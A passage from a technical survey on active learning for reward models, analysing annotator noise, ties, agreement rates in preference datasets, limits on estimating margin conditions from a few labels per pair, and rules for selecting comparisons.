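| 70% | 0.4 | 0.18–0.30 | 3.3–5.4 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.15–0.25 | 4.0–6.8 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.11–0.20 | 5.0–8.9 |

The earlier source with normally distributed rewards would give an agreement rate of about 64%.

Four labels per pair narrow these ranges considerably. At 75% agreement, annotators will divide two against two on about 28 of 300 pairs if every pair splits 85–15, and on about 56 if half the pairs are unanimous and half are ties. If the pilot finds 42 such pairs (14%), the error rate must be between about 0.17 and 0.21, and the saving between 4.7 and 6.0, ignoring sampling error.

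"Tie" answers make the agreement rate ambiguous. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas from different AI systems. Two annotators gave the same answer on 44% of the comparisons and picked opposite winners on only 10%. On the other 46%, one picked a winner and the other answered "tie". The formula above needs each annotator to pick a winner, so the simplest approach is to replace each tie with a coin flip. This gives an agreement rate of at most 67%, and less if some of the matching answers were both ties.

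Repeated labels from the same person help separate differences between annotators from inconsistency within each one. If each annotator has a personal margin and answers independently each time, the self-agreement rate is (1 + the average squared personal margin)/2. Suppose people agree with themselves on 80% of pairs and with each other on 70%. The average squared margin is then 0.6 for individuals and 0.4 for the population, and the difference of 0.2 is the variance of margins between people. If the two agreement rates were equal, the annotators would be interchangeable and all the noise would come from people varying their own answers. People who remember their first answer will appear more consistent than they are, so the repeats should come days later.

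*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) ran such a test. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same response on 68%. They repeated their choice on 74% of pairs where their original preference was strong and 59% where it was slight. With so few people, that difference could be chance, and the 68% is uncertain by at least 11 points. The study also selected pairs with substantial differences, so judgments of random pairs might be even less consistent.

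Even if every annotator had the same tastes, this much inconsistency would leave the best possible classifier with an error rate between 0.20 and 0.32. Recruiting like-minded annotators would therefore be unlikely to give a developer a guaranteed saving above a factor of five.

### What existing datasets show

Published agreement rates vary widely. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, compared with 60% to 75% in earlier work. Agreement was much lower in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each with two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of the pairs.

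Many of those disagreements probably involve ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that 26% of MultiPref annotations are ties. If two experts each independently called a tie on 26% of pairs, exactly one of them would call a tie on 39% of pairs. This figure is an overestimate because real ties cluster on certain pairs, but it shows how a 50% disagreement rate can arise without people often naming opposite winners.

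Other datasets also contain many ties. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, 148 of the 821 retained judgments (18%) were ties. Ties are more common on arena sites, where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that they make up 30% to 40% of votes in three datasets. It finds them more often on very easy queries and on queries with objective answers, which fits the earlier example of two correct answers to an arithmetic problem. This pattern suggests that a developer could predict some ties from the prompt alone and leave those prompts out of the pool.

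"Tie" answers do little to separate exact ties from slight preferences, and forcing annotators to choose doesn't solve this problem. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators had no tie option, and the developers averaged the three most similar verdicts for each pair and rounded the result. The rounded average was zero on 22% of pairs, which can happen when two annotators slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other. The developers excluded these pairs from training, along with the 10% on which even the three closest verdicts were far apart.

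Such filtering makes published agreement figures unsuitable for planning. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version used here gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. The raw HelpSteer2-Preference labels had a κ of 0.49. Keeping the three most similar labels and dropping widely scattered pairs raised it to 0.84, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.88. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 for a larger dataset of 40,476 pairs, also after removing outliers. Keeping the three most similar labels would show perfect agreement even if five people each chose between two responses by flipping a coin, because at least three of them would always agree.

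Ratings of preference strength depend on who collects them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company supplied annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, who mostly gave clear preferences for one response. Another company handled the other languages, where the most common rating was near a tie. The dataset's developers suspect that the companies trained their annotators differently, although the prompts in other languages may also have been easier. A developer can check what "slightly better" means by calculating separately how often a second annotator agrees with slight preferences and with strong ones.

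Annotators' judgments can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, where voters can say both answers are bad. It looked only at models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs of models with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher, but when voters picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model won about as often as before.

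This is good for comparisons, but active querying complicates it. If the learner selects harder pairs each month, a rise in ties or "both are bad" answers could come from the pairs or from stricter annotators. Repeating some pairs in every round would separate the two causes. In the Arena data, estimating each month's shift from other models' pairs reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

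### Contested pairs and confident reward models

Averages hide the pairs on which people want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined individual verdicts in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. They called a pair contested if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the verdicts were ties or slight preferences. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

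To find out why, Zhang and colleagues developed a list of ten causes from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each, and a pair could have several causes. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, prompts that allowed more than one reading in 20% and 22%, and factual errors and broken outputs in only 14% and 24%. The researchers concluded that most disagreements reflect personal preferences and that treating them as simple noise is a mistake.

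The frequency of contested pairs is not enough to show this, because four random labels include at least one dissent 40% of the time even when 88% of annotators favour the same response. The argument therefore depends on the classification by hand, which can be ambiguous. If one response is much longer than the other, a split could come from differing tastes for length or from annotators reading in a hurry. Asking the same annotators again would help to distinguish the two, since stable tastes produce the same split twice.

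In the second half of the paper, the researchers trained several reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. They report that the models favour one response about as decisively on contested pairs as on agreed ones. A model trained to predict average HelpSteer2 scores gave an average gap of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they did not. The gap was 1.34 for strongly opposed preferences and 0.86 when most annotators had called a tie. The gap for contested pairs was therefore between those for ties and clear wins, and closer to that for clear wins when the opposition was stronger.

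They also tested whether a small predicted gap indicates a contested pair. A score of 1 would mean contested pairs always have smaller gaps than agreed ones, and 0.5 would mean the gap does not help tell them apart. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that predict a spread of rewards for each response reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, still far from reliable.

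A developer therefore can't use an existing reward model's predicted gaps in place of the pilot. A rule that queries pairs with small predicted gaps won't reliably find or avoid the contested pairs.

### When noise helps or hurts active querying

In the textbook case, annotators make more errors when two responses are nearly tied. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) assumes that an annotator's chance of picking the truly better response increases with the reward gap, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Under this assumption, active querying can improve on random collection by a factor that grows with the desired accuracy if the function linking the gap to that chance is unknown, or by about 1.4 if the function is known and the pairs cover the features evenly. For *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference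 Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues simulated people facing dilemmas such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. When the simulated noise rose near ties, a Bayesian active learner still needed fewer questions than random selection.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Lee found that ties in Chatbot Arena are more common between models with similar win rates. But Jha found almost no relation in MultiPref between the quality gap of two models and how often expert and crowd majorities differed. They differed on 48% of comparisons in the most closely matched third and 51% in the most widely separated third. This does not rule out more noise near ties, because a weaker model can still write the better answer to a particular prompt. But it suggests that pairing strong models with weak ones may not produce much cleaner labels.

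#### Careless flips

If annotators give the opposite of their real verdict at the same rate ρ on every pair, each margin is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. An annotator who clicks at random on 20% of pairs has a ρ of 0.1, because half of the random clicks match their real verdict.

The table starts from an agreement rate of 75% and a best-in-class error of 0.20. The target excess error, measured against careful verdicts, is 0.01. Since the flips shrink every margin, the learner must reach a correspondingly smaller excess error against the labels it sees. The label counts use the rates without a margin condition, with d and the constants set to one.

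| ρ | Margins multiplied by | Agreement | ν | Random labels | Active labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 0.20 | 2,000 | 400 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 66% | 0.26 | 4,100 | 1,100 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 59% | 0.32 | 8,900 | 2,800 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 54% | 0.38 | 23,800 | 9,000 | 2.6 |

Active querying loses some of its relative advantage, although the labels it saves rise from 1,600 to nearly 15,000. Under the margin condition at α = 1/2, the same calculation multiplies both label counts by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 6.25 at ρ = 0.3, so their ratio stays the same. Paying for more careful annotators may therefore save more labels than any selection rule.

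#### Annotators of differing skill

A developer can choose which annotators label which pairs. A common model gives each person a reliability factor that multiplies the reward gap. Near a tie, the information in a label grows with the square of this factor, so one label from someone with a reliability of 2 is as informative as four from people with a reliability of 1. On a clear pair, the less reliable annotator's label can be more informative. At a gap of 3, the annotator with a reliability of 2 picks the better response 99.8% of the time, and the one with a reliability of 1 picks it 95% of the time. Because the less reliable annotator disagrees more often, their label provides over four times as much information about the size of the gap, provided that the developer knows both reliabilities and the Bradley–Terry formula holds. It therefore makes sense to send close pairs to experts and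 clear ones to cheaper annotators.

Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the annotator as well as the comparison. One of them, dual active learning, chooses both together to reduce the overall uncertainty about the reward weights. It allows an annotator's reliability to vary with the kind of prompt, whereas many of the other methods assume it is constant.

A pilot measures each annotator's skill only roughly. If an annotator errs on 10% of obvious pairs, a test with 20 such pairs estimates that rate with a standard error of about seven percentage points. Giving the same test to 50 annotators estimates their average error rate to within about one point. That average is precise enough for the flip table, but the individual estimates are too rough to decide whom to keep.

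Agreement with other people is a risky substitute for such a test. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer the short answer and 30% always prefer the long one. Every annotator is consistent, but those in the minority agree with a random colleague only 30% of the time. A developer who removes them as unreliable will eliminate the apparent noise, but will train the reward model on the preferences of a different population.

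#### Ties and opposed groups

In the nonparametric setting, exact ties cap the saving at about 1 divided by their share. If every tie that annotators reported were exact, the cap would be 5.5 for the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study and 3.8 for MultiPref. Some of those reported ties are surely slight preferences, so the true cap is probably higher.

Groups of annotators with opposed preferences can have a similar effect. If 60% of annotators always prefer the long answer and 40% always prefer the short one, two random annotators agree only 52% of the time, and finding the majority preference takes on the order of 25 labels. Better annotators would not reduce the number of labels needed, because nobody is making a mistake. An active learner designed to find a single winner may keep selecting such pairs.

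If annotators fall into groups, the pilot can show that people agree with themselves much more than with each other, and that someone who picks the long answer on one prompt tends to do so on others. Checking for the second pattern requires many labels per person and several people per prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which has both. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations.

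Active querying regains its advantage if the developer records who gave each label and fits a separate reward for each group, because the margins within a group are then large again. If the developer fits one reward for everyone, active querying may not regain its advantage. Keswani and colleagues simulated a related case in which the preference weights varied at random. Active querying beat random selection only when this variation was small compared with the range of the weights. When preferences changed drastically partway through and there were many features, active querying did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse.

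#### Shared bias

A bias that all annotators share doesn't lower their agreement. Suppose they like long answers enough to add 0.5 to the reward gap in favour of the longer one. In the source with normally distributed rewards, they will then prefer the truly worse response on about 14% of pairs. The excess error, measured against unbiased verdicts, is about 0.017. Collecting more labels can't bring it down to 0.01, and active querying only finds the wrong boundary sooner.

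Asking annotators for their reasons is unlikely to expose such a bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used a language model to classify the written explanations, and only 5.9% mentioned style, while 90.1% mentioned matters close to helpfulness. The developers took this as a sign that their instructions worked, but people who find a longer answer more complete may not notice that its length persuaded them. A better test is to include pairs in which an editor has changed only the length and see whether verdicts change.

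Comparing two kinds of annotator can also help if the developer has a suitable baseline. Jha took the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Noise alone could produce this figure. If all four people came from the same group and any two of them had a 70% chance of agreeing on each pair, then whenever the first two agreed and the last two agreed, the two sides would still contradict each other 9.2% of the time. To show that experts and crowdworkers really differ, the developer would have to compare this rate with the rate between two random halves of one group.

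#### When annotators see only hard pairs

All these calculations assume that verdicts on a pair don't depend on which other pairs the annotator sees. Active querying could break this assumption, because a rule that looks for near-ties gives people one difficult comparison after another. In a trial with human annotators, *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) observed that its selection rule chose more difficult pairs in the second half of each run, and that annotators rated more of the questions as difficult. However, *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that decisions close to a person's boundary, though probably the hardest to make, are necessary for locating the boundary exactly.

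Neither result shows that tired or discouraged annotators judge the same pair less accurately. A developer can test for this by putting some pairs into both a mixed batch and a batch of hard pairs, with different annotators for each. Even a small drop in accuracy would matter. If margins in the hard batches shrink by 15%, for instance from a 60–40 split to 58.5–41.5, active querying needs about 1.4 times as many labels. That cancels the saving expected from choosing near-ties with a known link. Mixing clear pairs into every batch costs little and guards against this, and those pairs also help determine the scale of the rewards.

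| Noise | Sign in the pilot | Effect on active querying |
|---|---|---|
| Rises near ties | Strong preferences are more repeatable than slight ones | Gains; by about 1.4 if the link is known, and by more at high accuracy if it is not |
| Careless flips at rate ρ | Mistakes on obvious pairs and identical responses | Still gains, but the saving without a margin condition shrinks |
| Exact ties | Several people answer "tie" on the same pair | The gain levels off in the nonparametric setting |
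| Opposed groups | People agree with themselves more than with each other | May lose with one reward for everyone; can gain with one per group |
| Shared bias | High agreement, but changing only the length changes verdicts | Reaches the wrong boundary sooner |
| Worse in hard batches | The same pair gets less agreement in a hard batch | Loses; margins 15% smaller cancel a saving of 1.4 |

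## Whether the margin condition can be checked

A pilot with four labels per pair measures how often annotators agree, but the largest savings in the theory depend on the exponent β, which describes how quickly pairs become rarer as their margins approach zero. A developer cannot determine β from a few labels per pair, even with unlimited pairs.

### Two populations that look the same

In population A, every pair has an absolute margin of 0.5, so 75% of annotators prefer the better response. In population B, three quarters of pairs are exact ties and annotators are unanimous on the rest. Suppose the developer randomises the order of the responses and asks three annotators about each pair.

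In A, all three choose the better response on 42.2% of pairs and the worse one on 1.6%, so they are unanimous on 43.75%. In B, they are unanimous on the 25% of pairs with a clear winner and, by chance, on a quarter of the ties, which adds 18.75% of all pairs and also makes 43.75%. The vote on every other pair is two to one in both cases, so the developer cannot tell A from B with three labels per pair.

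Yet A has bounded noise, the strongest margin condition, while B violates the condition for every β > 0 if ties count. The best possible classifier disagrees with annotators on 25% of verdicts in A and 37.5% in B. In the nonparametric setting, ties would limit the saving from active querying to a factor of 1.3 in B, but A has no such limit.

A fourth label separates these two populations, because four annotators split two against two on 21% of pairs in A and 28% in B. But other populations match even on four labels. In the earlier pilot, two annotators agreed 75% of the time and four split evenly on 14% of pairs. Two different populations could produce the same four-label counts, up to rounding. In one, a third of the pairs are exact ties and 93% of annotators agree on each of the others. In the other, there are no ties, and annotators split 69–31 on half the pairs and 96–4 on the other half.

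### What a given number of labels can reveal

The kth moment of η is the average of η^k over all pairs, which is also the chance that k random annotators all choose the first response in a random pair. With k labels per pair, the developer sees how often each vote count occurs. The expected frequency of each count is the average of a degree-k polynomial in η, so it depends only on the first k moments. Labeling more pairs therefore cannot distinguish two populations that share those moments.

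Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, stated this fact for coins with unknown biases, each flipped t times. They also proved that no method can always recover the distribution of biases to within an average distance of 1/(4t). With four labels per pair, every method therefore has an average error of more than 0.06 in η, or 0.12 in the margin, on some population. If there are enough coins, the error of their own method is at most a constant multiple of this limit.

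Randomising the response order makes the distribution of η symmetric around one half, so the odd moments of the margin are zero. A third label therefore makes the estimate of the average squared margin more precise but adds no new information about the distribution's shape. A fourth label makes it possible to estimate the average fourth power of the margin, and the next new information about the shape requires a sixth label.

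Extra labels rule out ties slowly, as a calculation using the classical theory of moments shows. Suppose margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so there are no exact ties. The table gives the largest share of ties that another population could have and still produce the same vote counts.

| Labels per pair | Ties that the counts cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 44% |
| 8 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
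| 100 | 3% |

Some populations are easier to estimate from a few observations per item. If two annotators agree on only half of all pairs, the average squared margin is zero and every pair must be a tie. Tian and colleagues used this reasoning on about 8,000 litters of puppies and found no sign that the chance of a male puppy varied between litters. They also estimated the distribution of delay rates for 25,156 flights from six to ten records per flight, and the result closely matched the distribution from more than 50 records per flight. A few observations per item can therefore be enough to estimate the overall distribution well, but β describes only the part next to zero.

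Treating each pair's observed vote share as its true η would be worse. With four labels, 62.5% of exact ties look like real preferences because they produce a 3–1 or 4–0 vote. In population A, 21% of pairs look tied although none are. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to F. M. Lord's work on test scores in the 1960s. They show that with t labels per pair, the error of this naive method shrinks only as 1/√t, while the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable has an error of order 1/t when t is small compared with the logarithm of the number of pairs. They also note that many distributions can fit the counts equally well, so software that returns only one can make the share of near-ties look much more certain than it is. A developer should instead compute the smallest and largest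 shares that fit the counts.

### Why β itself is out of reach

Telling a margin of t from an exact tie takes on the order of 1/t² labels on the same pair, and β describes what happens as t goes to zero. A population with evenly spread margins has β = 1. If every pair with a margin below 0.001 became an exact tie, no β > 0 would satisfy the condition, even though only one pair in a thousand would have changed. Noticing the change on any one of those pairs would take about a million labels. If those pairs instead moved up to a margin of 0.001, the population would have bounded noise and β would be infinite.

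A developer with a fixed target doesn't need to know the limit. If margins are spread evenly and the target is 0.01, the learner can get every pair with a margin below 0.1 wrong and still meet the target. The label count depends on the share of pairs below that level. In the nonparametric bound of Kpotufe and colleagues, the saving is roughly 1 divided by this share, whether the pairs are exact ties or just close. A share of 10% gives a roughly tenfold saving, and a share of 19% a roughly fivefold one.

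### What a developer can estimate, and on what assumptions

#### The share of near-ties over a stated range

Instead of β, a developer can report the share of pairs with margins below, say, 0.2 and 0.1. Estimating these shares assumes only that annotators answer independently and that the pairs are a random sample of the source. In the earlier source with 10% exact ties, the shares are 28.2% and 19.0%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.57 between 0.2 and 0.1. The exponent is 0.39 between 0.1 and 0.05, and 0.18 between 0.05 and 0.01. An exponent that falls as the margin threshold t shrinks suggests ties, and extrapolating from the larger margins would make the forecast too optimistic.

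Detecting a margin as small as 0.1 takes about 100 labels per pair, or 30,000 for 300 pairs. If margins are evenly spread, constants are one, and the developer stops labelling each pair once its winner is clear, the average falls to about 19 labels per pair, or 5,700 in total. That costs about $7,400 to $8,800 at the earlier prices. About 30 of the 300 pairs would be near-ties, and their share could be estimated to within roughly 3.5 percentage points.

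For a reward model with 100 features and a target of 0.01, the simplified minimax figure for active querying was 10,000 labels. The check meant to justify collecting them would itself use more than half that many. With 4,096 features, the same check would add only about 1.4% to the number of labels.

#### Pooling similar pairs

If similar pairs have similar preference probabilities, four labels on each of 100 pairs can replace 400 labels on one pair. The developer first has to choose a meaningful rule for which response's votes to count in each pair, such as always counting votes for the longer one. Even then, the pooled vote measures only the average margin. If half the pairs have a margin of +0.5 and the other half −0.5, the average is zero and the group looks tied, even though none of the pairs are.

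Collecting two labels per pair can expose this mistake. Two annotators agree on half the pairs if all of them are ties, but on 62.5% in the group with margins of +0.5 and −0.5. The agreement rate gives the average squared margin, and subtracting the square of the pooled margin gives the variance of margins within the group.

Without this check, the developer must assume a limit on how much η varies within a group. *Adaptivity to Noise Parameters in Nonparametric Active Learning* (Locatelli, Carpentier and Kpotufe, 2017) uses such a limit in its algorithm. Applied to a single group in which η varies by at most 0.05, the paper's rule would take about 600 labels for 95% confidence, and would name a winner only if the vote fell outside 30–70%. The paper cites earlier proofs that error bars computed from the data alone cannot, in general, be both always valid and as narrow as the unknown smoothness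 permits.

#### Reading the fitted reward gaps

The Bradley–Terry model is a much more powerful assumption, because under it every label helps determine the same reward function. The developer can then estimate the share of near-ties from the density of the fitted reward gaps at zero, using ordinary training labels rather than repeated votes on each pair.

But fitting errors blur the density near zero. The table uses three of the earlier made-up sources and assumes normally distributed errors that are unrelated to the true gap.

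| Source | True density at zero | Typical error of 0.5 | Typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| No absolute gap below 0.5 | 0 | 0.11 | almost 0 |
| 10% exact ties | a spike | 0.30 | 0.62 |

With typical errors of 0.5, the three sources look fairly similar, but they become easier to tell apart as the errors shrink. A developer can therefore fit the model on a small and a large part of the data and see whether the density at zero rises, falls or stays the same. With 100 features, it takes about 2,200 random labels to reach errors of 0.5 and about 55,000 to reach 0.1.

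All this assumes that a small fitted gap means a close pair. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested often gave large gaps to pairs that divided annotators, so the assumption needs checking. The developer can take new pairs with fitted gaps below 0.2 and have two annotators label each one. If these pairs have margins below 0.1, the annotators should agree on at most 50.5% of them. Agreement on 60% would mean that many of the supposed near-ties have clear winners, which the model may be getting wrong.

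#### An upper limit on ties

An upper limit on exact ties is enough if the developer only wants to know the worst case. Four annotators split evenly on 37.5% of exact ties, so if they split evenly on 14% of all pairs, at most 14/37.5, or 37%, of pairs can be ties. Using all the vote counts lowers this limit to 33%. The calculation requires no model of rewards or assumption about similar pairs, but the annotators must judge independently. If they copy one another, they split evenly on fewer ties and the limit is too low.

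A 33% limit on the share of exact ties guarantees little. Exact ties alone would not keep the saving below a factor of three, but near-ties reduce it further. Even if the developer knows the share of exact ties, Kpotufe and colleagues' bound also depends on an exponent for the near-ties, which the developer has to assume or estimate.

### Formal tests of noise assumptions

Computer scientists have recently asked whether an algorithm can test a noise assumption on the training data themselves. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, gave the first efficient method. It applies to halfspaces, which are classifiers with a flat boundary, and it assumes bounded noise and features with a standard Gaussian distribution. The algorithm takes random examples with one label each and either rejects or accepts and returns a classifier. It has two guarantees,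 each with high probability:

- If it accepts, the classifier's error rate is within ε of that of the best halfspace, whatever the true noise and features are.
- If the features are Gaussian and the noise is bounded as assumed, it accepts.

An acceptance therefore certifies the classifier but not that the noise is bounded, since the algorithm may also accept data that violate that assumption. This is how it can work with one label per example, even though such labels could never distinguish population A from population B. A rejection indicates that some assumption failed, but that assumption may concern the features rather than the annotators.

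To certify a candidate classifier, the algorithm has to show that no other halfspace is clearly better, but checking every alternative would take too long. In *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) cut the feature space into thin stripes parallel to the candidate's boundary. They check that the number of examples in each stripe, and simple averages of their features, are close to what a Gaussian would give. They also check that the candidate agrees with the labels often enough under many different weightings of the examples. If another halfspace were much better, some weighting would pick out the region where the candidate is usually wrong.

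Goel and colleagues' method runs in time polynomial in the number of features, d, and 1/ε, provided the noise rate stays a fixed distance below one half. At one half, certification becomes hard even though learning can be trivial, since every classifier is equally good if every pair is an exact tie. Certifying this means showing that no halfspace predicts the labels better than chance, and under standard hardness assumptions no efficient algorithm can distinguish random labels from some labels that have a hidden pattern. For a broad class of algorithms, the running time is at least about d^(1/ε²). With 100 features, ε = 0.1 and constants of one, this bound is 100^100.

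Ordinary Bradley–Terry data also contain pairs with noise rates arbitrarily close to one half, so the efficient method is not guaranteed to accept such data. The hardness proof uses completely random labels, so it does not rule out an efficient test designed for Bradley–Terry data.

Diakonikolas and colleagues extended the method to halfspaces whose boundary does not pass through the origin. The running time grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε when one answer is very rare, and they cite evidence that this is unavoidable. The extension matters little for a reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum of features, because its boundary already passes through the origin. It would matter if annotators had a fixed preference for whichever response came first.

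The smallest margin matters in both cases. If every absolute margin is at least m₀, the number of examples the 2026 method uses grows roughly as d^(1/m₀²), where d is the number of features. (The paper writes m₀ as β, which is unrelated to the margin exponent.) With 100 features, m₀ = 0.24 and all constants set to one, that is more than 10^34 examples. The paper gives evidence that efficient methods cannot avoid such growth.

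Language-model features are unlikely to be Gaussian, because prompts about code, medicine and poetry probably form clusters. A test for Gaussian features could then reject the data before checking annotator noise. Just listing the products of four features would take about 12 trillion terms for a model with 4,096 features. Even if the test accepted the data, the developer would already have paid for the labels, so the result could support the finished classifier but not a plan for collecting data.

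### Methods that adapt to unknown noise

Hanneke proved in 2011 that an active learner guided by disagreement can work without knowing β, the noise parameter that Castro and Nowak's method needs. The learner drops a candidate classifier once the labels show, with high confidence, that another is better. When near-ties are rare, the remaining candidates soon agree on most pairs, which automatically narrows the learner's search.

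This guarantee needs a finite disagreement coefficient, and even a finite one can greatly increase the number of labels needed. For the original version of the algorithm, the number of labels at β = 1 grows with the square of the coefficient. For 100 features spread evenly over a sphere, the coefficient's earlier range of 8 to 31 becomes 64 to 961 when squared. Hanneke's modified algorithm reduces this factor to the coefficient itself, which is still about as large as the tenfold saving at ε = 0.01. The approach also requires working with entire sets of classifiers, which Locatelli and colleagues point out can be computationally intractable.

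*Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition* (Wang and Singh, 2016) gives a simpler method for linear classifiers. The method divides a fixed label budget evenly among a few rounds, so 10,000 labels would make about seven rounds of 1,400. In each round it labels only examples close to the current boundary, fits a new boundary, and multiplies the angle within which the next boundary may lie by a factor r less than 1. The allowed angle may eventually become too small to contain the best boundary, but by then the remaining rounds can move the estimate so little that the error rate stays near its optimal order.

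The developer still has to choose an r below one half. In the notation used here, the method adapts to any β up to log₂(1/r). An r just below one half covers β = 1, but β = 4 requires an r of at most 1/16, and a smaller r increases the constant in the error bound. The method also requires that the best classifier be linear with its boundary through the origin, and that the features follow a log-concave distribution, such as a uniform or Gaussian one. Wang and Singh left open whether a method without such tuning exists when the developer specifies a target error instead of a budget.

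Locatelli and colleagues assume only that η is smooth, without knowing how smooth. Their algorithm, which Kpotufe and colleagues later adapted, runs with a series of guesses at the smoothness, starting with the least smooth. A function smoother than the guess still satisfies the weaker assumption, so the winners found in those runs remain valid, and later runs can add to them but never overwrite them. The algorithm stops labelling a region when the winner is clear, so it doesn't need β. The method requires an upper limit on how steeply η can change, and it must be able to query any point in feature space. Its fastest rate also requires the pairs to cover the space fairly evenly. *Nonparametric adaptive active learning under local smoothness condition* (2021) aims for the same kind of guarantee under a more general smoothness assumption.

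It would be simpler to run the learner at several noise settings and choose the best result on held-out data. Locatelli and colleagues warn that the validation error could then be larger than the improvement being sought. For example, a held-out set of 1,000 random verdicts measures an error rate of 28% only to within about 1.4 percentage points, which is more than a target excess error of 1 percentage point.

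Random collection can also adapt to the margin condition. *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning* (2008) explains that choosing the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels on randomly collected examples gives faster rates under a margin condition, even when its exponent is unknown. Adaptivity therefore lets an active learner benefit from favourable noise, but does not give it an advantage over random collection.

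It also doesn't let the developer predict how large the saving will be. An adaptive learner could run on either population that fits the earlier pilot, but in the nonparametric setting, ties in one of them would limit its saving to a factor of about three. The developer still needs to estimate how common near-ties are, or measure the saving directly in a small trial against random collection.

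## Choosing a rule for selecting comparisons

A selection rule gives every unlabelled pair a score, and the developer sends the pairs with the highest scores to annotators. Some published rules give high scores to pairs whose two responses have nearly equal rewards under the current reward model, while others give high scores to pairs whose predicted rewards are far apart. These choices suit different purposes, because labels on close and clear pairs provide different information about the reward.

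### What one label reveals

Suppose Bradley–Terry holds and the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let x be the difference between the two responses' features, and p the chance that an annotator prefers the first response. One label then adds

p(1 − p) · x xᵀ

to the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the labels determine the weights. The outer product x xᵀ is a table with the product of every two entries of x. Contributions from different labels add up, and the inverse of the total approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in the fitted weights.

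The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a tie, but the outer product grows with the difference between the responses. Suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and friendliness, each with a weight of 1. The developer may be unsure about the balance of the weights, which changes when one rises and the other falls by the same amount, or about their scale, which changes when both are multiplied by the same factor.

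| Difference in accuracy, friendliness | Reward gap | p(1 − p) | Information about balance | Information about scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −2 | 0 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0 |
| +0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |
| +1.2, +1.2 | 2.4 | 0.076 | 0 | 0.44 |

The top two pairs are both exact ties, but one label comparing an accurate, cold answer with a friendly, inaccurate one is as informative as 400 labels comparing two nearly identical answers. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, therefore recommend comparisons with a large difference in features and an uncertain outcome. They point out that a chess match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

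Clear differences are useful for learning the scale. If the scale is the only unknown, a label on a pair with gap g carries g² · p(1 − p) units of information about it. This is largest when the gap times the margin, g · (2p − 1), equals 2, which happens at the gap of 2.4 and 92% agreement given earlier. The information is 0.44 there, compared with 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.17 at a gap of 5.

If careless annotators reverse their verdicts at random on 10% of pairs, the most informative reward gap falls from 2.4 to about 1.8, and the information from a comparison at that gap falls from 0.44 to 0.18. This happens because the errors make it hard to tell one large majority from another.

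Sometimes a developer needs to learn both where preferences switch and how steeply they change. In the earlier example of long and short answers, the reward gap might change linearly with the question's complexity, with an unknown threshold and slope. For this model, *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) gives a D-optimal design, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about the threshold and slope. The design collects labels at the two complexity levels where the preference probabilities are 17.6% and 82.4%, avoiding both ties and near-unanimous pairs.

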